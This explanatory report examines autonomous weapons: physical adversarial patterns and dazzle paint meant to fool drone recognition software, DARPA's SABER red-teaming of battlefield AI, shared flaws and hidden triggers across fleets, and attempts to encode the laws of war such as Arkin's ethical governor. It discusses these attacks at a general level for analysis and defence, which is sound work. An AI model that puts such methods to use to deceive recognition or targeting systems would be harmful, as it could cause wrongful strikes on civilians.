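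Shrestha and colleagues also compared their decals with ordinary ones of the same size and found that between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against object detectors came from having something on the vehicle. Woo and Lee found a smaller effect of this kind in their computer tests. They list no such comparison for the printed patterns, so some of the drop they measured outdoors may have come from covering the roof.

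### How much of this works on a battlefield?

Armies already try to deceive recognition software, mostly with crude methods. In 2023 Russia began covering parked bombers with tyres. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed that this makes it hard for many vision models to identify an aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. She did not cite a case of a missile or drone missing because of the tyres.

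By June 2026 Russian crews were painting trucks in bold stripes (Newdick, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, 2026). Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin explained that the stripes make a truck look unlike the pictures used to train the recognition software. A Russian military channel thought the stripes were unlikely to affect current attack drones, but said only practice would show (Charter 97, *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"*, 2026). Nobody appears to have published hit rates for striped and plain trucks. Stripes would do little against a drone whose pilot has already marked the truck and whose software only follows it.

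Laboratory attacks will probably work less well in the field. Researchers usually know the model's weights and control the camera, while a soldier faces mud, shadow, motion blur and an unknown viewing angle. A weapon may also compare camera and thermal images, so the pattern would have to deceive both sensors. However, Gupta and Passerone describe a patch that hid pedestrians from visible-light and infrared detectors at once, so a second sensor makes deception harder but not impossible.

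Other features of war help the attacker. Assuming that the attacker knows all the model's weights is less artificial than it sounds, because drones are captured and some models are public. An army can also test a pattern on real enemy drones every day, and the pattern may be worth painting on trucks even if it saves only one in ten. For a weapon aimed at people, even a low rate of deliberately created false targets would be serious. The experiments therefore don't show that the danger is negligible, but they also give no reason to expect a printed sheet to disable every drone that flies over it.

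### What SABER has produced

DARPA created SABER to replace this guesswork with tests. Its *SABER* page says such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to AI on the battlefield remain largely unknown. The programme is building a red team, a group authorised to attack its own side's systems to find their weaknesses.

Army Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who manages DARPA's SABER programme, wants its red team to attack more than the model. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marked eight points of attack, from the scenes where an army collects its training data to the feed that reaches the finished model. The red team may combine physical tricks with hacking and electronic warfare. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently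 Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the attackers will receive more information in some tests than in others, which should show how much it matters to assume that attackers have full knowledge of the system.

In the first exercise, the team attacks a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, and the measure of harm is how much it slows down. In the second, the team attacks a drone on a reconnaissance or strike mission, and the measure is how often the mission fails. Only the second exercise bears directly on weapons that select targets.

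BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract and Lockheed Martin a $4.7 million one in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published any SABER test results by early December.

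The timetable makes this unsurprising. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four months of preparation, nine months with ground vehicles, nine with drones and a final period for writing up. If the programme started in February 2026, the drone exercise would begin around March 2027. Some results may stay secret, because Bastian's slides separate classified from unclassified work. The programme's main target is a 40% improvement in a score that rewards attacks for being damaging, quick and cheap. Outsiders may also find that result hard to interpret, because a red team could achieve it by making a weak attack much cheaper.

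### The argument that autonomy makes hacking more dangerous

Even if attacks on recognition software seldom succeed, one success could affect many weapons. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, developed this concern in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. He measured the danger of a failure by the damage a weapon could do before a person regained control. A faulty weapon under close human control may make one wrong attack, but an autonomous one can keep attacking wrongly until it runs out of ammunition, and others of the same type may fail in the same way.

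The argument's first premise is that no person notices the error. A roof pattern that hides a car from software does not hide it from someone watching the video, so an attacker who faces both must deceive both. If operators would have rejected four out of five mistaken targets, removing the operators multiplies the mistaken attacks by five. The premise matters less for decoys, which can be meant to fool people too. On December 2, 2026, Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described dummy weapons that Russian troops had placed in plain view, near better-hidden real ones, to mislead Ukrainian drone operators.

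The second premise, that every copy has the same flaw, is close to a plain fact about software, because two drones with identical model weights give identical scores to identical pictures. But drones rarely receive identical pictures. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations, the attacks' success fell steeply with height, which suggests that one pattern would mislead only some copies.

The third premise is that an enemy can share a pattern that fools the weapon faster than the weapon's owner can fix the flaw. The enemy can send the design to every unit the same afternoon, while the owner has to notice the failures, work out the cause, retrain the model and install it. Moore contrasted a six-month fix with an enemy who replaces the tyres with something else the next day. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones*, Humphreys describes the same cycle for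 striped trucks, where retraining takes thousands of new pictures and the enemy can then change the paint.

However, an army can stop launching a flawed weapon long before it can repair the flaw. If it launches 50 a day, takes four days to notice the problem and needs two more to get the order to stop to every unit, it will have launched 300. If it launched all its drones in one night, it would have none left to hold back. The premise is therefore strongest for large simultaneous attacks and for weapons that stay in the air for hours without a radio link.

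### The same average, a different worst case

If an army has 1,000 weapons and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If instead the only danger is a shared flaw that an enemy has a 1% chance of exploiting, and exploiting it makes every weapon fail, the expected number is still 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. The last row below shows the weapons divided equally among four versions of the software, each with an independent 1% risk.

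| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance that none fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent risks | 10 | 0.004% | Effectively zero |
| One shared flaw | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| Four versions with separate flaws | 10 | About 96% | 1 in 100 million |

Most real fleets would fall between the first two rows. If *N* weapons each fail with probability *p* and the correlation between any two failures is *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far that number typically is from the average. The standard deviation is about 3 weapons with no correlation, about 32 with a correlation of 0.1, and about 100 with perfect correlation, so even a modest common weakness makes the number of failures much less predictable.

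This matters because harm can grow faster than the number of failures. A hospital that can treat the victims of one mistaken strike may be unable to cope with fifty such strikes, and a government might take a thousand simultaneous mistakes for a deliberate offensive. If the failure instead stops the weapons from attacking, losing 10 would be a minor problem, but losing all 1,000 at the start of a battle could decide its outcome.

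The calculation may understate the chance that an enemy exploits a shared flaw and overstate how many weapons would then fail. An enemy will look harder for a flaw that affects 1,000 weapons, and may save it for the day it would do the most damage, so the true chance could exceed 1%. But the attack also has to reach the weapons. If only 50 of them fly over a painted decoy before the army stops using them, at most 50 can fail because of it. A trigger that depends on a date, or false data sent to every weapon at once, comes much closer to the all-or-nothing case.

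### Can armies contain a shared flaw?

The most direct remedy is to vary the software across the fleet. With four independent versions, losing the whole fleet becomes extremely unlikely, but the chance of losing a quarter of it is almost 4%, which is higher than the chance of losing all of it was with a single version. Keeping the versions independent is difficult. *VFACamou* (2026) reports success rates from 40% to 96% for one method of computing clothing patterns against eight detectors, and the printed clothes used a pattern trained against only one of them. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 scale model succeeded between 66% and 73% of the time against three groups of detection models.

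These results suggest that buying from four suppliers gives much less than fourfold protection, especially if all four adapted the same public model or used the same pictures. Four versions also need four sets of tests and repairs. If putting all of that effort into a single version cuts its risk from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of failures falls from 10 to 1, and the worst case becomes ten times less likely, though just as bad.

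Under staged release, an army might install an update in 50 weapons, watch them for a month and only then extend it to the rest. Armies should do this because it is a good way to find ordinary faults. But it offers little protection against a hidden trigger, since an enemy who can wait will not use it until the rest have the update.

Human supervision restores the check that is missing under the first premise, provided the supervisor has a working link, a clear picture and enough time. Jamming can cut the link, and one person supervising 100 drones cannot study each picture. A supervisor who watches only the number of attacks could still notice that it has suddenly tripled and stop further launches, even without knowing why. Limits built into the weapon, such as a maximum flight time or number of attacks, work without a link and directly reduce the damage that concerned Scharre.

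The remaining objection is that human crews also make shared mistakes. A false intelligence report can send a dozen crews against the same wrong building. Scharre answers that people vary, so the next crew may notice what the last one missed, while another copy of the same program will repeat the error. He is usually right, though crews vary less when they are under the same orders.

Even if human errors were completely independent, autonomous weapons might still do better on average. If crews attacked the wrong target 3% of the time, they would make about 30 wrongful attacks in 1,000. An autonomous weapon with a 1% rate of ordinary errors and a 1% chance that a shared flaw compromises every copy would average about 20. In 99 cases out of 100 it would make about 10 wrongful attacks, and in the remaining case all 1,000 would be wrongful. A commander who looks only at the average would choose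 the autonomous weapon, but one who must rule out 1,000 wrongful attacks would keep the crews or never launch that many copies at once.

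## Writing the laws of war as rules a machine can follow

An autonomous weapon needs instructions about what it may attack, even if nobody has hacked it and its camera misreads nothing. Soldiers get their instructions in ordinary language, and commanders rely on them to use judgment where the instructions are incomplete. Programmers have to fill those gaps before launch, and some legal duties leave far more gaps than others.

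### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule has a sharp test, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, which two honest people with a speedometer will apply the same way. A standard, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, requires judgment about how much care the road and weather demand. Legislators often choose standards because they cannot foresee every case, so a programmer who replaces a standard with a rule is deciding cases that the legislators left open.

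Most duties in IHL contain some of each.

| Duty | Sharp part | Part that calls for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on blinding laser weapons | Never use them | Very little |
| Mission boundary in the rules of engagement | Never attack outside it | None |
| Protection of hospitals | Never attack one | Whether fighters are misusing it, and whether they have had a fair warning |
| Distinction | Never attack civilians or civilian objects | Whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting, or an object contributes effectively to it |
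| Hors de combat | Never attack someone who has surrendered | Whether a gesture clearly expresses an intention to surrender |
| Precautions | Call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | What is feasible in the time available |
| Proportionality | None | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive |

Machines are well suited to the duties near the top. A drone with a reliable position fix can check a boundary or a list of hospitals more consistently than a tired pilot. But it depends on accurate data, so even a precise ban on attacking hospitals won't protect a clinic that moved into a school last week and isn't on any map.

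Rules are much harder to write for people who fight without belonging to an army. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause a certain level of harm, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe. A camera can record the digging, but whether he has lost his protection depends on what he put in the hole and why. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, stresses that these are guidelines to help a person interpret a situation. He thinks it is a mistake to treat distinction as a rule for sorting people into two categories.

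### The ethical governor

The best-known attempt to program the laws of war came from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. In 2006 he proposed the project to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. He and two colleagues built a prototype called an ethical governor, after the device that limits a steam engine's speed, and tested it on a simulated drone.

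The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It can block an attack or change how the drone conducts it, but it cannot start one. It runs only while a person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility.

First, a module turns sensor readings, maps and intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is within the kill zone". The recognition software also supplies a certainty, *λ*, that the target belongs to a given class, and mission planners set the minimum certainty, *τ*. If *λ* is below *τ*, the drone may manoeuvre for a better look but may not fire.

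The governor then checks its prohibitions. Those drawn from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and two people must approve any change to them. Those drawn from a mission's rules of engagement go into short-term memory. Each entry has an English description for the operator and a logical form for the computer.

Passing these checks is not enough. The governor also looks for an order that covers the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". Arkin calls these orders obligations, but they work as permissions too, because the governor blocks any attack that none of them covers. If *F*₁ to *F*ₘ are the prohibitions and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ the orders, the condition for going on to choose a weapon is:

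*λ* ≥ *τ*, and not (*F*₁ or … or *F*ₘ), and (*O*₁ or … or *O*ₙ)

A single prohibition therefore outweighs any number of orders, and the drone holds fire by default.

In the cemetery scenario, the simulated drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside its kill zone. It identifies them with high confidence, and the controller proposes an attack. But the map marks the cemetery as a cultural landmark, and one prohibition has the logical form "target discriminated and target within proximity of cultural landmark". Both conditions are met, so the governor blocks the attack and reports which prohibition applied.

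The outcome is humane, but the program applied a stricter rule than the law does. The prohibition's English description bans attacks on cultural property, while its logical form bans attacks on anyone near such property. Enemy soldiers do not gain legal immunity by standing in a cemetery. Arkin's team chose the stricter rule, and someone also had to decide that a cemetery counts as a landmark and how close is "near". Programmers with the same freedom could have made the rule looser than the law.

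### The search for the least harmful option

If an attack passes the governor's checks, a second procedure chooses the weapon and the point of release. It starts with the most effective weapon, tries every release point that would destroy the target, and discards those that break a prohibition. It then estimates the deaths and damage from each remaining point and keeps the one with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's importance, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon qualifies, the governor blocks the attack.

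Arkin's team tested this on an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a block of flats to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor rejected release points that would damage the hospital or the flats. It allowed the attack after finding a point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

This was the least harmful way to use that bomb, but another weapon might have done less harm. The search stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release point, so it never compared the bomb with the drone's four Hellfire missiles. In the team's made-up figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away, whereas a Hellfire had a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. If the missiles' chances were independent, firing all four would have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, chance of success.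 A commander might reasonably prefer the bomb, since Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. But here the order of the search determines which weapon is used, and an officer reading the list of prohibitions would not notice this.

### Distinction as a classifier

The governor gets its facts from recognition software, which Arkin's team acknowledged others still had to make accurate enough. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2012) objects that the governor therefore contributes nothing to distinction, because it cannot itself tell the difference between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank".

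Suppose a drone has 10,000 people in view, of whom 100 are combatants. Its classifier correctly flags 95% of combatants and wrongly flags 1% of civilians. It therefore flags 0.95 × 100 = 95 combatants, missing five, and 0.01 × 9,900 = 99 civilians. As in the earlier example of vehicles on the road, more than half of the 194 people it flags are civilians.

If *p* is the share of combatants in the crowd, *s* the share of them that the classifier catches and *f* the share of civilians it wrongly flags, the share of marked people who really are combatants is:

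*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

Engineers can improve *s* and *f*, but *p* depends on where the commander sends the drone. Along a front line where 9,000 of 10,000 people are combatants, the same classifier would mark 8,550 of them and only 10 civilians. Engineers therefore can't show from its test scores alone that it is good enough. For 95% of the people it marked in the first crowd to be combatants, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.05%.

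Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It does not define doubt as a percentage, so whoever sets the governor's minimum certainty has to choose one. A marked person in the first crowd has a 49% chance of being a combatant, which surely leaves doubt, but a 95% chance would still mean killing one civilian for every 19 combatants.

A second look helps less if it repeats the first look's errors. A farmer with a long tool over his shoulder, for example, may look like a rifleman both times. A second look that repeats half of the false alarms leaves about 90 combatants and 50 civilians, whereas one with independent errors would leave the same number of combatants and about one civilian.

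These figures also assume that somebody labelled the training pictures correctly, but the law doesn't define civilians by how they look. Sharkey points out that the Protocol defines them negatively, as people who are not combatants, which gives a programmer nothing to detect. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of a frightened civilian and a threatening fighter, whom a soldier can tell apart only by understanding their intentions. The same arithmetic applies to human sentries, who also raise many false alarms, but they can sometimes ask a question or remember that it is market day.

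### Why proportionality resists a formula

A programmer might try to write proportionality as *H* ≤ *k* × *A*, where *H* is the expected civilian harm, *A* the military advantage and *k* the harm each unit of advantage justifies. Planners can at least estimate *H* from the number of people likely to be in each building, but they still have to decide how to weigh injuries and ruined homes against deaths. The treaty also doesn't settle whether a strike sure to kill five civilians is as bad as one with a 10% chance of killing fifty, though the average number of deaths is the same.

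Military advantage, *A*, has no unit. Destroying a bridge may bring a great advantage if an enemy division plans to cross it tomorrow and almost none if the division has gone another way. Without a unit, *k* has no meaning, and states have never agreed on a value for it.

Arkin's prototype avoids this problem with a table. An officer rates the target's importance from 1 to 5, and the rating determines the highest permitted category of civilian damage: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. Arkin's team described the values as purely hypothetical, but any table like this has the same weakness. The ratings are ranks, so a target rated 4 is not twice as important as one rated 2. The table sets no limit at level 5, although an attack on even the most important target can be disproportionate. The officer and the programmer still make the legal judgment,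 the officer by rating the target and the programmer by deciding where "medium" ends.

Armies have used a simpler rule, a limit on expected civilian deaths. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses one such limit from American military practice, the Non-combatant Casualty Value, to test AI models. A machine can easily apply a limit of, say, five deaths, but the limit is a policy choice, not the legal test. It would allow an attack expected to kill four civilians to destroy one broken-down lorry, which would surely be unlawful. It would also rule out an attack expected to kill six, which might be lawful if it stopped a missile aimed at a crowded city. Such a limit makes sense as an extra prohibition, but not as permission for every attack that falls below it.

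Sharkey separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the munition and aim that do the least harm, and he says the US military already has software for this. In his example, better software might reduce the number of children killed in a strike near a school from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all. Arkin's search procedure addresses the easy problem and leaves the hard one to the officer's rating.

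Commanders have no formula for judging proportionality either, and two of them may disagree about the same strike. This weakens any argument that a machine needs a formula to make that judgment, and language models do not work from one. But a commander knows the plan for the wider battle and can defend the decision to a superior or a court. The commander may be able to keep making that judgment even when the weapon selects its own targets. A commander could decide that attacks on tanks in one empty valley would be proportionate for the next hour, and the weapon could hold fire if the conditions behind that decision changed, such as if a bus entered the valley. This only works where the commander can foresee what might change.

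### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

Arkin built the governor to support a larger claim. In outline, Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, argues as follows:

1. Soldiers keep committing war crimes, partly because of fear, anger and stress.
2. Machines need not have these weaknesses.
3. Machines will eventually gather and combine information better than soldiers can.
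4. Engineers can make machines follow the law and their orders, at least in narrow situations.
5. If machines then break the law less often than soldiers, using them will save civilians, and armies may even have a duty to use them.

Hardly anyone disputes that soldiers commit war crimes. *Warfare* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. These figures measure loyalty, not how often such killings happen, but they suggest that official records miss some. Sharkey argues that human failings do not show that machines would do better, and he would rather spend the money on training, monitoring and accountability. Arkin answers that war crimes have persisted despite laws and better training. Some crimes also begin with an order, and even a machine that feels no anger would carry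 out a criminal order if its programming allowed it.

Arkin's best point about machines is that they do not need to protect themselves. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that fails to stop, while a robot can wait and risk destruction. Sharkey mocks the general praise of fearless robots by noting that landmines and washing machines are fearless too, but this doesn't answer the checkpoint example. Asaro gives a better reply, that a remotely controlled robot also keeps the soldier out of danger. Arkin notes that drone crews have still committed abuses from a safe distance. Safety therefore does not prevent every abuse, but it doesn't follow that removing the crew would.

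He also hopes machines would avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. He cites the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Software with no power to fire might have prevented the disaster by warning the crew that they were misreading the evidence.

Both sides have been partly right about perception. In 2012 Sharkey expected machines to achieve limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. Cheap drones now recognise tanks and lorries, which is faster progress than his forecast suggested. But Bondar, assessing drones in Ukraine, concluded that nobody had solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian, which Sharkey had thought might be computationally intractable.

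Arkin and his critics also read the law differently. He told Robohub that the logic in his system did not have to be deep because the rules are "so explicit in many cases". *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* draws on Asaro to argue the opposite, that the laws of armed conflict are a "menagerie" of treaties, agreements and domestic laws, and that soldiers often find their rules of engagement vague. The rules on boundaries and protected sites are explicit, as Arkin says, but those on proportionality and direct participation in hostilities are not. Arkin partly concedes this by limiting his claim to "bounded morality", meaning narrow and highly specific situations, and he says that machines need not reproduce all of a person's moral faculties.

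Sharkey also objects to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin proposed a "guilt" function, a number that rises with each perceived ethical violation and disables the weapon when it passes a limit. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and says "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. He is right that nobody should mistake the number for remorse, but his comparison does not refute Arkin's practical claim, because a thermostat may keep a care home at a safe temperature more reliably than its owner would. The function's main weakness is that the number rises only when someone reports a violation to the machine.

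Asaro argues that, however accurate the machine, nobody may lawfully or morally take a life without an informed human decision, just as a court may not hand a verdict to a computer. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have allowed, but still considers it wrong, on grounds connected with the principle of distinction. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend such weapons, also without relying on the number of lives saved. Better test results would therefore not settle the dispute for everyone. Arkin's conditional claim is hard to reject for readers who think the main purpose of IHL is to reduce suffering, but those who think victims are owed a human decision will reject it whatever the error rate.

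Even on Arkin's own terms, autonomous weapons should be compared with soldiers assisted by software, not soldiers working alone. Asaro argues that any software good enough to replace soldiers could advise them instead. Suppose crews choose the wrong target 3% of the time, a governor blocks four out of five of those mistakes, and an autonomous weapon errs 1% of the time. Crews with a governor would then err only 0.6% of the time. The army would get much of the benefit Arkin wants while leaving the decision to a human. But this arrangement fails once jamming cuts the crew's link to the weapon.

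Arkin is more cautious than his reputation as a defender of these weapons suggests. He expects machines to outperform soldiers "but not soon and not easily", and lists recognising people who are hors de combat among the unsolved problems. He does not propose using the weapons in current counterinsurgency campaigns, and he supported a moratorium until they meet international standards. He opposes an outright ban because he thinks it would be premature and hard to enforce. Human Rights Watch and Sharkey want a ban because they do not expect the technical problem to be solved, and Sharkey fears that armies under pressure would use the weapons even if they were not ready. That fear looks justified, since no public account of the Russian drones that apparently choose their own targets mentions anything like a governor.

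### Newer attempts to turn orders into code

Engineers now have better tools for checking a machine's actions while it operates. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a civilian version, in which developers write social, legal and ethical rules in a formal language and separate software enforces them.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose something similar for armed forces. A planner would write an ordinary mission order and pair its paragraphs with precise clauses that state what the machine may do and under what conditions. The approving officer's signature would put the clauses into force, and a chip in the vehicle would check each manoeuvre against them, with or without a radio link. If the link failed, the machine's authority would expire at the limits of time and area set in the plan. For some kinds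 of attack, several officers' systems would each have to approve.

Blycha and colleagues use an unarmed search-and-rescue drone in the mountains as their worked example and leave lethal weapons to a later paper. Their proposal looks useful for precise limits, and its records would show who approved which version of an order. But they also want to turn "commander's intent" into clauses, which is much harder. Armies explain the intent behind an order so that subordinates can act sensibly when the order no longer fits the situation.

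An instruction can be worded as a rule but still be a standard that requires judgment. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives ten rules of engagement for a robotic checkpoint, which constrain a language model that plans the mission. One bans force unless "hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence", but no sensor measures intent, so the model still has to judge it. Another restricts the system to watching and reporting whenever it suspects that non-combatants are present. That rule is clear, but far stricter than IHL. At a busy checkpoint, it would rule out force almost all the time, even against a gunman.

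### ASIMOV

DARPA is trying to measure how well autonomous weapons could follow ethical norms. It issued a call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, on January 25, 2024. The acronym refers to Isaac Asimov, whose stories explore how his fictional Three Laws of Robotics go wrong. In December DARPA (2024) named seven contractors, including CoVar, Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales. CoVar has an $8 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

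ASIMOV's contractors are developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a given system is to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or the software to control them. The contractors simulate many versions of a situation at increasing levels of difficulty. DARPA measures performance against "military operational values", the principles that guide military personnel during operations, and puts particular weight on following the commander's intent.

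With DARPA funding, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues at Penn State and Lockheed Martin have proposed a score for each of the Pentagon's five principles of responsible AI. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives a 0 to a proposed use that would be illegal and a 1 to one that meets the legal minimum, as defined by a military lawyer. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that minimum. Letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as an A for deliberately reducing civilian harm even when this puts the attacker at some disadvantage, or a B for acting honourably.

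To justify the score, the team breaks the claim that the weapon acts ethically into smaller claims until a test can observe each one. One test case is the convoy between the hospital, the flats and the taxi, now in many variations. This improves on a single demonstration because testers could move the hospital closer or replace the taxi with a full bus, and find out exactly when the system stops attacking. The results will apply to real weapons only if the simulated sensors make the same kinds of mistakes as real ones.

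The score itself is less convincing, because Arkin and colleagues do not define what the percentages measure. It is hard to say what would make one lawful attack 20% more lawful than another. If a higher percentage means fewer civilian deaths, the score measures only harm, which proportionality weighs against military advantage. The lawyer who sets the minimum score still has to judge what is excessive, and a commander reading the score might never see that judgment.

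When announcing the contracts, ASIMOV's programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA promised to make the work public and open the eventual tools to everyone, but its *ASIMOV* page reports no results. A good benchmark could still help by exposing systems that fail easy cases, such as a clearly marked hospital, even if nobody agrees on how to score the hard ones.

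## When the machine obeys a wrong rule

Programmers will sometimes write wrong rules, whatever benchmarks ASIMOV eventually produces, and a weapon that is working perfectly will carry them out. The hypothetical drone that killed families on a village bus was following such a rule.

### Telling a wrong rule from other failures

A weapon malfunctions if it attacks when its written rule does not permit it, or does not attack when the rule does. If the weapon follows its rule but the rule does not match both the law and the commander's intent, the rule is mis-specified. Some mis-specified rules are too strict, like the ethical governor's ban on attacking soldiers in a cemetery. The more dangerous ones permit attacks that are unlawful or that the commander did not intend.

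Perfect sensors and software that described every object correctly would eliminate recognition errors, such as a drone killing a sweeper because it classified a broom as a rifle. They would not prevent a drone from killing a farmer whose rifle it had correctly detected, because the fault there is in the rule. With trained models, the wrong rule can be built into the training labels, where it is harder to notice. If an army tells its annotators to label every man with a rifle "combatant", the model may reproduce their labels perfectly and still misclassify civilians under the law.

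A lawful order can also kill civilians. Suppose a commander watches an ammunition depot for two days, finds no sign of civilians and orders a strike, which kills a family hiding in the cellar. The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time, so this attack may have been lawful. That defence is weaker when the weapon is autonomous. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that users must allow for every reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike. If a commander activates a drone at noon and it attacks outside a school as the children leave at three, the commander should have foreseen that they would be there.

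### Five mistakes and six hard cases

Rules go wrong in at least five ways:

- A proxy drifts away from the legal category it stands for, as when "has carried troops" outlasts the troops' presence on the bus.
- The rule lacks an exception that its authors forgot or could not express.
- Two rules conflict, and the program's order of priority settles a question that nobody meant it to settle.
- A fixed threshold replaces a judgment that should vary with the circumstances.
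- An army carries a rule into a setting for which nobody wrote it.

*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) offers realistic cases for testing such rules. Written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, it describes a fictional war between two states, Alpha and Beta, and a later insurgency inside Alpha. Each scenario sets out a mission, several ways to use an autonomous weapon, and conditions that users can make favourable, adverse or uncertain. The compendium includes legal questions but deliberately leaves the answers to governments.

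The table applies simple hypothetical rules to six hard cases, some of which resemble UNIDIR's.

| Case | Rule as written | What the weapon does | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrendering soldier | Attack anyone in enemy uniform | Kills him with his hands up | Spare anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender |
| Farmer with a rifle | Attack anyone carrying a rifle on this trail | Kills him | Spare him unless he is taking a direct part in the fighting, and presume in doubt that he is a civilian |
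| Armed child | Attack anyone who fires on the convoy | Kills a twelve-year-old who fires | Does not forbid the attack outright, but requires all feasible precautions |
| Medic | Attack armed soldiers unless they wear a red cross | Kills a medic wearing a red crescent | Spare medics, who may carry light weapons for self-defence, unless they commit hostile acts outside their duties |
| Shared bridge | Attack a convoy on the bridge if at most three civilian vehicles are near | Attacks beside a full bus, but not beside four empty vans | Weigh the expected civilian harm against the advantage of this attack |
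| Human shields | Destroy any launcher about to fire; never attack within 50 metres of civilians | Always attacks or never does, depending on which rule has priority | Protect the civilians, and attack only if the expected harm to them is not excessive |

### Surrendering to a drone

Adding an exception for people with both hands raised would not fully fix the first rule, because it would miss a soldier with a wounded arm, or one who lowers his hands to climb out of a trench. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of armed forces, treats surrender as a process with three phases: attempted surrender, processing and completed surrender. The limits on force depend on the phase. The weapon would therefore have to record who had begun to surrender and keep track of that person, not just recognise a pose.

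*The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023) describes Ukraine's procedure for surrendering to remotely piloted drones. A Russian soldier contacts a hotline, goes to an agreed place, faces the drone and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then leads him to Ukrainian troops. Soldiers have also surrendered where no Ukrainian troops were present. DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, reports one such case near Kharkiv, citing an essay by two US Army officers.

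A programmer could probably automate much of the hotline procedure, because both sides agree on the place and the signals beforehand. Surrender is harder to automate when a soldier meets an attack drone unexpectedly. He must make his intention to surrender clear, and the enemy must have a feasible way to accept. Lawyers disagree about whether ground troops can surrender to an aircraft at all. In Iraq, an American Apache crew killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that the insurgents could not surrender to a helicopter.

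In the Articles of War essay, military lawyers William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte prefer to judge each case by its circumstances. They argue that a remote operator who can see the soldier, answer him and escort him has enough control to accept his surrender. Their argument does not easily extend to a drone that nobody is watching. If a programmer adopted the Apache crew's legal advice instead, the drone would apply a disputed opinion about one encounter to all of them and make no exception for surrender.

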